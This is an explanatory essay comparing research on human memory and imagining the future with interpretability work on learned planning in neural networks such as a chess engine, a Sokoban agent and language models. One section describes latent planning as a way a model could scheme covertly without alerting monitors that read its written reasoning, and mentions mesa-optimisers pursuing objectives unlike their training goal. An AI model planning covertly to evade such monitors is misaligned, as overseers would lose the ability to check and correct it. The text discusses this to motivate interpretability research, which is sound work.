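# What research on human memory and imagination of the future suggests about detecting learned planning in neural networks

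## What are prospection and learned planning, and why compare them?

Prospection is forming and evaluating mental representations of possible futures. For example, a person imagining tomorrow's dinner with friends might combine a table remembered from one evening with a guest's late arrival remembered from several others into a new scene. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples or rewards instead of following hand-written rules, sometimes do something that looks related. In one chess puzzle, the network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero gives away a knight, a move that makes sense only because a rook can deliver checkmate two turns later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network contains information about such later moves and that this information influences the move it picks now.

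Research on human memory suggests that people imagine the future using many of the same processes they use to remember the past. Interpretability, a younger field, studies what happens inside trained neural networks, and some of its researchers have begun to look for planning there. It is not yet clear whether the memory research can guide that search. If people build imagined futures from memories, the parts of a network that hold its memory might be a good place to look for its plans. However, researchers in the two fields often mean different things by "planning" and "model".

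### Memory and the four forms of prospection

Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as last Friday's dinner. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, for instance that fish spoils quickly. The same difference applies to thoughts about the future. Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2016), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking*, divide prospection into four forms:

- Simulation is constructing a detailed representation of a future event or state: picturing the table and the faces around it.
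- Prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is, or how one will react to it: guessing that the late guest will be late again, and how annoying that will be.
- Intention is setting a goal: deciding to cook fish.
- Planning is identifying and ordering the steps toward a goal: buying the fish before the shop closes, then starting the rice.

Each form can be more episodic or more semantic. Picturing next week's meeting is episodic, and thinking about the state of the environment in twenty years is semantic. Szpunar and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree because many cases fall in between, such as a student who imagines a successful career without imagining any particular day of it.

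The memory research covers these forms unevenly. Schacter, Benoit and Szpunar (2017), in *Episodic Future Thinking*, observe that studies under that name almost always concern episodic simulation. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a cue, imagines a related future experience and describes it aloud, and the researchers count the details. The participant doesn't have to choose between options or put steps in order. The best-known result about memory and the future is therefore about imagining events, and applying it to planning requires a further inference.

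Szpunar and colleagues offer some evidence for that step. They describe brain-scanning studies in which people planned how to reach personal goals, such as getting out of debt. The planners used the same core brain regions as people who simulate future events, but those regions worked closely with a separate frontoparietal network that helps control goal-directed thought. That network also supports performance on the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving beads between pegs, in which a person's own past is of little help. Even in people, then, memory regions seem to be only part of what planning requires.

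### Planning, and behaviour that only resembles it

Researchers who study decisions use "planning" to mean more than putting steps in order. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define it as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. This definition includes much of what the four-part scheme classifies as simulation and prediction. A slightly looser definition is more practical for networks, where planning can mean choosing a present action by using representations of later actions or states and their consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, express much the same idea as three requirements. The system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences,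 and act under their influence.

A system looks ahead if it represents later actions or states and uses them in its present choice. Search also requires the system to generate several possible futures, compare them and discard the worse ones. A chess player who spots one winning sequence and plays its first move has looked ahead. If she tries out three candidate moves in her head and rejects two, she has searched. Search can quickly require a lot of computation, because K options at each of N steps give K^N sequences. With thirty legal moves a turn, there are 810,000 sequences after four turns. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the chess network looks ahead, while *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network handles several lines of play.

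A planner also needs a world model, in the sense of stored knowledge of which state follows from which action. Many papers use the term for something weaker. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world in a form that a simple function can read, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose controller contains a simplified floor plan with the robot's place in it. This robot has a world model by their definition even if nothing inside it represents where a left turn would take it. Finding a map inside a network is therefore evidence for one ingredient of planning, but calling the map a world model can suggest that the network also represents the effects of actions.

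Habit is the hardest thing to separate from planning. A habit ties a situation directly to an action that worked before, with no representation of what comes next. A commuter who turns left at the church every morning out of habit gets to work as quickly as one who consults a mental map, and an observer would notice no difference until the road closed. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, call this problem a central challenge for research on animal planning, since several other strategies can produce behaviour that fits planning.

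Outcome devaluation is a classic psychological test of whether an animal's action depends on a prediction of its outcome. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, either by pairing it with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill, and returns the lever, which no longer delivers food. After moderate training, the animal presses less. It has never experienced the lever leading to something unwanted, so its pressing must have depended on a prediction of that particular food. After very long training, the animal may keep pressing despite the devaluation. The lever presses look the same in both cases until the food is devalued, so only that change shows that the mechanisms differ.

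Better tests can also fail to distinguish planning from memorised responses. If a task has only a few configurations, a heavily trained animal may learn to recognise each one and attach an action to it, and computer models of that strategy make choices very close to a planner's. To avoid this problem, Pereira and colleagues changed the start and the goal on every trial, in mazes where the shortest route often led away from the goal at first. Their mice strongly favoured the shortest route. The problem is worse with trained networks, which see far more examples than any laboratory mouse. Jenner and colleagues point out that a chess network might learn to play a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) from its geometry alone, without representing the capture that follows.

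### The networks, and how they learn

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The numbers a given input produces are called the network's activations. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units.

Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so can keep working on a problem. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. It updates its internal state three times before each move, so it could in principle form and change a plan before acting.

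A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on a sequence of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of one. In Leela, each position is one of the 64 squares of the board. Every position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and other components then transform the information at each position. A language model's heads can copy only from earlier text, whereas Leela's can connect any two squares. Leela's fifteen layers run once for each board, so any look-ahead has to happen within that single pass.

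Learned planning is planning that a network acquires through training, without a planning procedure built in by its designers. Model-free reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that led to reward, and the designers supply neither a world model nor a planning procedure. Language models start by learning to predict the next token, also without a planning module. If planning turns up in either kind of system, it came from training. In contrast, MuZero, a well-known game-playing system, plans by design because it applies a hand-designed search algorithm to an explicit model of its environment. The term "model-free" describes the training method and does not rule out an internal model. Li and colleagues mention a navigation agent, trained without any explicit world model, in which researchers found evidence of an internal map.

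### Why anyone needs to look inside

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read that text for signs of trouble. This works only if the model writes down the important steps. Latent planning is planning that a network does in its activations without writing it in its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that it could let a model scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, without alerting an outside monitor. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write that tests of behaviour alone may underestimate how much a model plans.

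The examples in both papers are harmless, such as a model writing "an" because the word "accountant" is coming, and a model's capacity for latent planning does not mean it has a hidden aim. But these small cases can show whether a model's text is a complete record of how it arrived at its next words. If the record is incomplete for articles and rhymes, a monitor has less reason to trust it on larger matters.

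Researchers worried about learned planning before there was evidence of it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training might produce a network that searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. They called this mesa-optimisation. The network might search even though its programmers never intended it to, and its objective might differ from the one used in training. They also argued that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser, since a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. The kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues describe in chess would not meet their definition, which requires both search and an explicit objective.

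### Tools for reading and changing a network

Kuperwajs and colleagues note that human planning is internal and unobservable, so psychologists mostly infer it by fitting models to people's choices. Researchers can record and change any activation in a trained network, and most of the evidence for learned planning comes from doing so.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A probe has to be simple because a complex classifier could compute the answer from raw information that the network only passes along. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training comparison probes on the Sokoban board alone. Li and colleagues include the same safeguard in their definition, which says a network has learned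 a world model only if no equally simple function could read that model directly from the input.

Even a careful probe shows only that a network contains some information, which the network may never use. Ma and Rui had language models complete rhyming couplets and examined their activations at the line break, before the second line begins. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from these activations. In two of those three models, replacing the activations had almost no effect on the rhyme.

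The main remedy is to replace activations in this way, which is called activation patching. To patch a chess network, a researcher runs it on a board and on a slightly altered board, perhaps with one piece removed. The researcher then runs the network on the original board again, but overwrites a single activation with its value from the altered board. If the preferred move changes, that activation carried information on which the move depended. Ablation is a cruder method that removes or silences a component to find out what the network can no longer do. Silencing a component can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the question, so researchers need to compare any failure with the damage from silencing other components.

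Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way, such as making it write a different rhyme. To choose the direction, researchers need to know what it represents. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents an identifiable concept. Single units often don't qualify because they respond to several unrelated things, so Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. One feature may respond to accountants and little else. A researcher can set it to zero or multiply it by five, then check whether the model still writes "an".

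### The inference from people to networks

People seem to reuse parts of their memory when they imagine the future. A network that plans may likewise reuse the parts that represent its past and present, so a researcher looking for plans should start with those parts.

"Reuse" here means that the same parts serve both memory and planning, which can happen in two ways. In content reuse, the representations are the same. A person might use their memory of a kitchen to imagine a dinner there, or a network might represent a box that will be on a square in five moves with the same pattern it uses for a box there now. In machinery reuse, the same operations retrieve or combine the material, whatever it is. For example, the attention heads that fetch an earlier word from the text in a transformer might also carry information about a word still to come. A network could show either kind of reuse without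 the other, and the two require different experiments.

The idea is somewhat plausible even without evidence from brains. A future Sokoban board contains the same kinds of elements as the present one, so a network that already has a code for boxes and walls could efficiently reuse it to represent future states. However, the human evidence is mostly about simulation and is disputed in places, and gradient-trained networks need not solve the problem the way brains do.

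The inference is best treated as a heuristic about where to search first, which experiments can support or refute. It could be true but useless, because almost every part of a small network represents the present in some way, so starting with those parts would exclude very little. The heuristic is useful only if a plan could also be elsewhere in the network, and if researchers who start with the memory parts find plans more often than those who start with an equal number of randomly chosen parts.

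## Does imagining the future reuse episodic memory in people?

The idea that people use episodic memory to imagine the future owes much to a patient known as K.C. After a head injury in a motorcycle crash, he could not remember any particular event in his life. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) recounts that he also described a mental "blankness" when he tried to imagine what he might be doing in the future. He still had his general knowledge, including facts about his own life. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who described the case in 1985, suggested that people need to remember past episodes to imagine future ones.

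K.C.'s injury was extensive, so his case can't show which part of the brain is needed for remembering or imagining. It also can't show that both failed for the same reason, since the accident might have destroyed two separate abilities. Later researchers therefore looked for patients with smaller injuries and scanned healthy people. They also tried to change what people imagine by training their recall or disrupting part of the brain.

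Other amnesic patients, like K.C., keep some ability to think about the future in general terms. *Escaping the Past* (Schacter, Addis and Szpunar, 2017) describes one who could not imagine events in his own future but could still name problems the world might face, such as global warming. Race and colleagues later found that eight amnesic patients could also name such problems but had trouble elaborating on them. Only one of the eight had damage confined to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form lasting memories of events.

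### Patients with hippocampal damage

*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) was the first systematic study of imagination after hippocampal damage. The researchers tested five amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and ten healthy people matched for age, education and IQ. Each participant imagined ten scenes from short cues and described them aloud. Seven cues named ordinary settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three concerned the participant's own future, such as a possible Christmas event. The researchers told everyone to invent something new rather than describe a memory.

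The researchers scored the richness of each scene from 0 to 60, using the number of details, the participant's own ratings and a scorer's judgement of quality. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy participants 45.1. The patients did worse on both ordinary scenes and personal futures, so their difficulty was not specific to the future.

The patients' scenes also lacked spatial coherence. After each scene, participants chose statements that fitted what they had imagined, such as "it was a collection of separate images". The patients averaged 0.1 on an index calculated from these choices, while the healthy participants averaged 3.7. One patient repeated the task with relevant pictures, sounds and smells provided and did no better. That suggests he had trouble assembling the material and not just finding it, though this was a test of one person.

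The patients had probably not just forgotten what they were doing, because Hassabis and colleagues kept a reminder of the cue available throughout and the patients did not repeat themselves as a forgetful person might. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* reports a very similar deficit in a new group, with average richness scores of 24.2 for the patients and 47.5 for the healthy participants.

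However, Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that their patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* cites that study and two others in which such patients gave a normal amount of detail. Even in the 2007 study, only four of the five patients were impaired.

Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, respond that the patients in the 2010 study were not really amnesic. Their memory deficits were mild, and their scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. If so, these patients could both remember and imagine events, and their intact imagination needs no special explanation. But Maguire also co-wrote the 2007 study, and others disagree about how impaired the 2010 patients were. Teghil, Wiener and Boccia (2025), in *Cortical Gradients Support Mental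 Time Travel into the Past and Future*, cite the 2010 study as evidence that imagination can be preserved when memory for recent events is impaired.

Differences in task may also explain some of the disagreement. A patient who is free to pick any future event can choose one that needs little new construction, perhaps by relying on general knowledge or an old memory that survived the injury. A fixed cue makes this harder. But the fixed cues in the 2007 study were for commonplace scenes, so general knowledge should have helped there as well.

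The exception in the 2007 study, a patient called P01, is harder to dismiss because his amnesia was severe. He had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus but could still construct scenes normally. According to Mullally and Maguire, brain scans showed increased activity in the remaining part of his right hippocampus while he did so. They infer that this tissue could support simple scenes but not episodic memory. This is plausible, and the scans give it some independent support. That support is essential because a theory that explains every spared patient by leftover tissue would otherwise be very difficult to refute.

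People with developmental amnesia, which results from hippocampal damage early in life, raise a similar problem. Jon, a patient with this condition, performed normally on imagination tasks in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*. Another patient, H.C., at first appeared impaired, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she performed comparably to healthy participants. In *Scene construction in developmental amnesia*, Mullally, Vargha-Khadem and Maguire (2014) set out two explanations: either leftover hippocampal tissue supports their performance, as in P01, or the patients compose their descriptions from general knowledge without using the hippocampus. Mullally and Maguire favour general knowledge because these patients find the task effortful and don't seem to truly visualise a scene.

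If that is right, two people can describe a future event in equal detail by different means. Counting the details can't show which means each person used, much as watching a commuter can't show whether they are following a habit or planning their route.

### Overlap in brain scans

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. In *Remembering the past and imagining the future* (2007), Addis, Wong and Schacter used it to scan people as they recalled past events from their own lives or imagined future ones. Participants saw a noun and a time period, such as a week, a year or five to twenty years, for 20 seconds. They pressed a button once they had an event in mind, then spent the remaining time adding detail. The button press separated the construction of an event from its elaboration. Control tasks required general knowledge or imagery but no personal event.

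Remembering and imagining activated many of the same regions, especially during elaboration. These regions, often called the core network, include parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, the medial temporal lobe (where the hippocampus lies) and the posterior parietal cortex. The left hippocampus was active for past and future events in both phases, while the right was active only during the construction of future events. Addis and colleagues proposed that the left hippocampus retrieves details and the right helps combine them into something new.

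Later results support the overlap better than they support this division of labour. Teghil and colleagues combined 82 experiments on autobiographical memory with 32 on imagining one's future. They found nine clusters of activity common to both, including one in the left hippocampus and neighbouring cortex. No region was more consistently active for memory than for imagination. Only one was more consistently active for imagination, in a part of the right temporal cortex that other research links to general knowledge. If imagining the future requires extra recombination by the hippocampus, we would expect a difference there, but the analysis found none.

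The evidence for the hippocampus, the most famous part of the network, was also fragile. Studies with null results often go unpublished, so Teghil and colleagues tested whether their findings would hold up after adding invented studies with randomly placed activity, numbering 30% of the real ones. The left hippocampal cluster for imagining the future was then no longer significant, but most of the other clusters were. The analysis also pooled the construction and elaboration phases, which could have hidden an effect limited to one of them.

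Overlap between remembering and imagining on brain scans is compatible with content reuse, machinery reuse, or neither. A region that appears as one active patch contains a huge number of neurons, and the two tasks could activate different ones. The tasks could also share a region because both involve telling a story or picturing oneself.

### Building new events from old memories

Participants in these experiments might sometimes be remembering rather than imagining. A person asked about next month's dinner could recall last month's and change the date. In 2009, Addis and colleagues devised a way to prevent this, which Schacter and colleagues describe in detail. Participants first listed many memories, each with a person, an object and a place. The researchers shuffled these details across memories, then asked participants in the scanner to imagine events that included the new combinations,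 such as a cousin from one memory, a suitcase from another and a beach from a third.

The hippocampus was strongly active during this task, so copying whole memories cannot explain all of the earlier results. It was about equally active whether participants placed the invented event in the future or the past. As with the hippocampal patients, the important factor seems to be imagining an event rather than placing it in the future.

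The same experiment found differences within the shared network. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports that the back of the hippocampus and some visual regions were more involved in remembering real events, while the front of the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex were more involved in imagining events, past or future. So even a structure that both tasks use may not do the same thing in each.

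Another possible explanation for the hippocampal activity is that people were storing their new scenarios in memory. Martin and colleagues tested this in 2011. Ten minutes after the scan, they gave participants two details from each imagined event and asked for the third. The hippocampus had been more active for events participants later remembered, so some of what looks like imagination in a scan could be memory formation. Gaesser and colleagues tried to remove this effect by analysing only remembered events and controlling for how new the details were. Activity was still higher when participants first combined the details than when they imagined the same event again, but in a different part of the hippocampus from the one earlier studies had emphasised. Schacter and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions about the role of each part.

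Experiments with repeated details come closer to testing content reuse. A brain region often responds less strongly when it processes the same thing again. In 2014, Szpunar and colleagues used this effect by asking participants to imagine events in which only the person, only the place or only the overall scenario recurred. Regions associated with people responded less when the person recurred, and regions associated with places responded less when the place recurred. This suggests that people assemble an imagined event from separate components, each represented in areas that also represent that kind of content in other tasks. The experiment didn't directly compare remembering with imagining, so it doesn't show that a remembered person and an imagined one have the same neural code.

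People's mistakes provide some further evidence of reuse. After participants combined parts of real memories into an imagined event, they sometimes mistook it for something that had actually happened. Schacter and colleagues regard such errors as a side effect of a flexible memory system that can combine its parts in new ways. However, the researchers supplied the memory fragments in these experiments, so the results don't show how often people build imagined events this way on their own.

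### Changing what people recall and imagine

Madore and colleagues tested whether briefly training people in recall changed how they imagined the future. Participants watched a video and then either practised recalling specific details of its people, objects and actions or gave general impressions of it, such as how well made it was. Those who had practised recalling details later included more episodic details both when they remembered past events and when they imagined future ones. The number of general or factual details did not change.

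The researchers also needed to rule out a change in how much people said. Older adults recall and imagine events in less detail than younger adults, but an earlier study found that they also give less detail when they describe a picture in front of them. Part of the age difference may therefore come from how people talk rather than from a shared memory process. Schacter and colleagues report that the recall training had no effect on picture descriptions or word definitions, so it did not just make people more talkative. The training also increased activity in the hippocampus and other core regions when people imagined the future.

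This is good evidence that memory and imagination share some process, because changing one affected the other. It is less clear which process the training changed. It might help people retrieve details or build a scene around them, or it might encourage them to attend to specifics in any task that involves events.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt activity in part of the cortex, and is the nearest human equivalent to ablating part of a network. Teghil and colleagues describe a study in which Thakral and colleagues applied inhibitory stimulation to the left angular gyrus, a parietal region in the core network. Participants then described both remembered and imagined events less specifically and found the tasks harder. In another study, by Bonnici and colleagues, stimulating the angular gyrus made memories less specific and made people less likely to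 relive them from a first-person perspective.

The stimulation results show that at least one shared region matters for both remembering and imagining the future, which scans alone could not establish. They provide little evidence about the hippocampus, which is too deep for ordinary magnetic stimulation to reach directly. They also don't settle whether the angular gyrus holds the content of an event or helps a person experience it from a point of view.

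### What general knowledge contributes

Research on semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, suggests that imagining the future takes more than recombining particular memories. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* (Irish and Piguet, 2013) compares people who have this disease with people who have Alzheimer's disease, which in its early stages impairs memory for recent events but leaves general knowledge relatively intact. In semantic dementia, general knowledge fails first, and memory for recent events is relatively spared, especially on tests that don't depend on words. Yet people with semantic dementia have marked difficulty imagining the future. Pendleton and Clayton describe the events these patients imagine as fragmented and implausible.

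One explanation, the semantic scaffolding hypothesis, is that general knowledge provides a framework for imagined events. To imagine a birthday party, a person needs to know that such parties have guests and a cake before filling in a particular friend's face or the taste of the cake. The hypothesis fits the one region that Teghil and colleagues found to be more active for future events. It also fits the fact that remembering is usually easier than imagining, since a person imagining an event has to supply the structure that a real event already has.

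Loss of general knowledge is the most natural explanation for why patients with semantic dementia have trouble imagining the future, but it isn't the only one. Irish and Piguet note that hippocampal atrophy in these patients can equal or exceed that in comparable patients with Alzheimer's disease, so hippocampal damage might be part of the cause. But if so, it is puzzling that they still remember recent events fairly well. Imagining might also simply be harder than remembering, and so fail sooner as the disease progresses.

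### Three explanations for the overlap

The constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which Schacter and Addis proposed in 2007, holds that people extract details from episodic memory and recombine them into possible future events. It involves content reuse, because the details come from memory, and machinery reuse, because similar processes rebuild a past event and assemble a future one. It explains the results of the recall training and recombination experiments well. Mullally and Maguire object that it does not explain why patients with hippocampal damage also have serious trouble navigating.

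Their preferred account, scene construction, holds that the hippocampus builds a spatially coherent setting in which details can be placed. Remembering a dinner, imagining one and working out a route to the restaurant all require such a setting. This explains why the patients' imagined scenes are fragmented, and why they can still vividly imagine single objects. The patients also fail to imagine scenes that involve neither themselves nor a particular time, and *The Hippocampus* uses this to argue against the idea that the hippocampus is responsible for projecting oneself through time. On the scene construction account, remembering and imagining both rely on the hippocampus to build a scene, and the scene's content could come largely from general knowledge.

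These two hypotheses are similar in that both involve putting pieces together. They disagree mainly about whether space has a special role and whether the pieces need to come from particular memories. Hassabis and colleagues offer some evidence that they don't need to. Their healthy participants rated their imagined scenes as only slightly similar to anything they remembered, averaging 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. But a person who drew small fragments from many memories might give the same rating without knowing where the fragments came from.

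On a third view, which Addis has argued for more recently, one system uses past experience to simulate both events that happened and events that might happen. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian similarly treats remembering as a way of imagining the past. *Episodic representation* describes simulation as the dominant view, in both psychology and philosophy, of what the episodic system is for. If this view is correct, remembering and imagining share one system, and we can't single out either as reusing the other.

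The single-system view has trouble explaining patients who lose one ability and keep the other. P01 could construct scenes despite dense amnesia, while people with semantic dementia struggle to imagine the future despite relatively good recent memory. If remembering and imagining were the same process, damage should affect them equally. Addis can reply that they differ in degree, with remembering depending more on strong links among an event's details and imagining more on general schemas. This makes the view more plausible but also harder to test. It does predict stronger activity in several core regions during future thinking, but Teghil and colleagues did not find this in most of them.

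Researchers have established that remembering and imagining the future use overlapping brain regions, and they have good evidence that imagining partly depends on those regions. Damage to the hippocampus often makes imagined scenes poorer, and disrupting the angular gyrus makes both memories and imagined futures less specific. The evidence doesn't show that every kind of future thinking needs episodic memory, or that remembering and imagining are one process. There is currently better evidence that imagining reuses the machinery of memory than that it reuses the content of memories.

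### From imagining to planning

There is less evidence on planning. In the scanning studies, the hippocampus was among the core regions active while people planned how to reach personal goals, and Schacter and colleagues report that more hippocampal activity was associated with more detailed and specific plans. Recall training also affected how well people solved problems that required working out the steps to a given goal. Both results suggest that episodic detail can enrich a plan, but they don't show that people need it to choose well.

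Kwan and colleagues (2012), in *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, offered K.C. choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. Like most people, he valued a reward less the longer he would have to wait for it, and his choices were as consistent as those of healthy participants. Yet he could neither imagine what he would do with the money nor explain why he chose to wait. This suggests that at least some sensible decisions about the future do not require episodic simulation. However, each question stated the amount and the delay, so K.C. did not have to work out what any action would lead to.

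Vikbladh and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, studied choices that did require this. Researchers call such choices model-based because, unlike habits, they rely on a model of the world. The study compared healthy people with epilepsy patients who had had the front of one temporal lobe, including part of the hippocampus, removed as treatment. The patients used less model-based planning. Those with larger lesions in the right hippocampus had more difficulty with it, even after the researchers accounted for the total amount of tissue removed.

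This is the most direct evidence here that the hippocampus matters for planning as well as for picturing events, although epilepsy and surgery may have affected the patients in other ways. Healthy participants who planned more tended to be better at remembering locations relative to the boundaries of a space, and this relationship was weaker in the patients. The memory that supports planning may therefore be more like a map of what leads where than a record of particular events.

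## How do brains represent future steps, and do trained recurrent networks learn the same codes?

A person who knows every street between home and a restaurant still has to represent the route they will take tonight, and researchers have found two ways brains might do this. In the hippocampus, cells that stand for different places can fire in quick succession, tracing a possible path one place at a time. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, separate groups of neurons stand for successive future steps and are active at the same time.

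In an artificial network, a probe applied at a single moment could read a whole route if the network represented every place on it at once, but it would read only one place if the network represented them in sequence.

### Replay in the hippocampus

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Researchers who record enough of them can work out where the rat is from the cells alone. When the rat sleeps or stops to eat, the same cells sometimes fire in an order that traces a path through places where the rat is not, which is called replay. According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a replay lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while the rat needs seconds to run the same path. The name is slightly misleading, because the hippocampus also represents alternatives to what the animal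 did or is about to do.

The best-known evidence that replay serves planning comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. They recorded from rats that had learned the location of a goal in an open arena. Before a rat set off, its place cells fired in brief sequences that tended to run from its current position to the goal and predicted the path it then took. This was true even for trips the rat had not made before, so the sequences can't all have been copies of earlier journeys.

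Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) came to the opposite conclusion in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*. They designed a task to encourage replay just before rats made a choice from memory. The content of the replay was unrelated to the rats' next choice. Replay favoured places where the rats had been rewarded in the past and places they had not visited recently, which suggests that it was helping to preserve memories.

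*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) also casts doubt on whether replay is used to plan routes. Four rats ran a maze in which some arms delivered a shock. Nearly all the replays happened at the main reward site between trials, and they traced safe arms no more often than shock arms. Only two rats had any replays at the point of choice. One of them had two, both tracing a path up a shock arm, and the rat then took the safe arm.

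That last observation could count for either side, because an animal that imagines a bad option and then avoids it is planning, even though its replay and its choice disagree. A mismatch is weak evidence against planning, and a theory that fits both matches and mismatches is hard to test. Gillespie and colleagues found no relationship between replay and choice in either direction, which is more of a problem for the planning account.

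Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats sometimes had to find a route from a new starting point, whereas a rat choosing between a few familiar maze arms may have little to work out. Confirming this would require comparing both kinds of task in the same animals.

### Planning and memory preservation in people

In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for both functions in one experiment with people. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is fast enough to follow replay.

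Participants moved between two "worlds". Each world had two paths, and each path was a fixed series of three pictures ending in a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. Each world also had two starting screens, which showed different shapes leading to the same two paths. Suppose a participant picked a diamond on one screen and earned a high reward, and their next visit to that world began on the other screen. A participant who knew the paths would pick the shape that led to the same place, but the earlier reward would not help someone who had only learned to pick diamonds. Participants made equally good use of the last reward whether or not the screen had changed, so they were using their knowledge of the paths.

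The researchers had trained a classifier to recognise each picture from a participant's brain signals. They applied it to the moments before a choice and checked whether signals for pictures from the same path appeared in order. They found forward sequences with about 70 milliseconds between pictures. These were stronger when the starting screen had changed, which is when knowledge of the paths was most useful. Sequences from the other world showed no such effect. After participants had seen their reward and had nothing to decide, replay was instead stronger for paths they had visited less recently.

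This suggests that both sides of the rat dispute could be right, but about different moments. It doesn't show that replay determined anyone's choice. The planning analysis combined both paths in the current world, so it links replay to how useful planning was, not to which option the person picked. The researchers also didn't interfere with replay to see whether choices got worse.

### When a state is worth replaying

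In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule that could produce both kinds of replay. An animal has limited time, so it should replay whichever state will improve its future rewards the most:

value of replaying a state = gain × need

Gain is how much more reward the animal can expect from one visit to that state if the replay improves its choices there. Need is the number of future visits it expects to make, with later visits counting less.

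For example, suppose a rat that turns left at a junction 75% of the time has just discovered that turning right leads to ten pellets and turning left leads to four. With its old habits, it would average 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 pellets per visit. If replaying the junction reversed its preference, it would average 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5, a gain of 3. If the need is 0.8, because the rat will probably be back soon, the replay is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A second junction might offer a gain of 10, but if the rat hardly ever goes there and the need is only 0.1, replaying it would be worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. Replaying a third junction that the rat passes constantly is worth nothing if the rat already makes the best choice there.

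*Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* describes rodents re-imagining places they recently visited, places they might visit next, and places associated with unusually large rewards. The rule explains much of this, because places just ahead of the animal have high need and places that lead to a newly discovered reward have high gain. Gillespie and colleagues found that rats also replay places they have not visited lately and are not about to visit, which is harder to explain unless the rule also accounts for forgetting.

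Alternatively, the brain may select what to replay without calculating future benefits. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, propose that selection depends on how strong an experience is, how similar it is to others, and whether the brain has just replayed it. They also point out that replay can construct sequences the animal never experienced, so a new path in replay does not by itself show that the animal was evaluating that path.

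Even if Mattar and Daw are right, an animal might not be planning at the moment it acts. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes Mattar and Daw's proposal as one in which the brain uses past experience to train habits during rest or sleep. The animal would look ahead before it reached the junction, so a researcher who recorded only there would see a habit.

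### A network that learns when to imagine

Replay might also change a choice immediately, by altering ongoing activity instead of the connections between neurons. Jensen and colleagues discuss an earlier model of this kind, from 2024, in which the prefrontal cortex influences what the hippocampus replays and then updates its own activity in response to the replay.

The model is a recurrent network of 100 units that plays a maze game on a four-by-four grid. In each 20-second game, it has to find a hidden goal, then return to it from random locations as many times as possible. At every step, the network can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds of game time, or simulate a sequence of up to eight moves, called a rollout, which takes 120 milliseconds. During a rollout, the network samples moves from its current action probabilities and predicts where each would lead. It then receives the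 sequence as input, along with its prediction of whether the sequence reached the goal.

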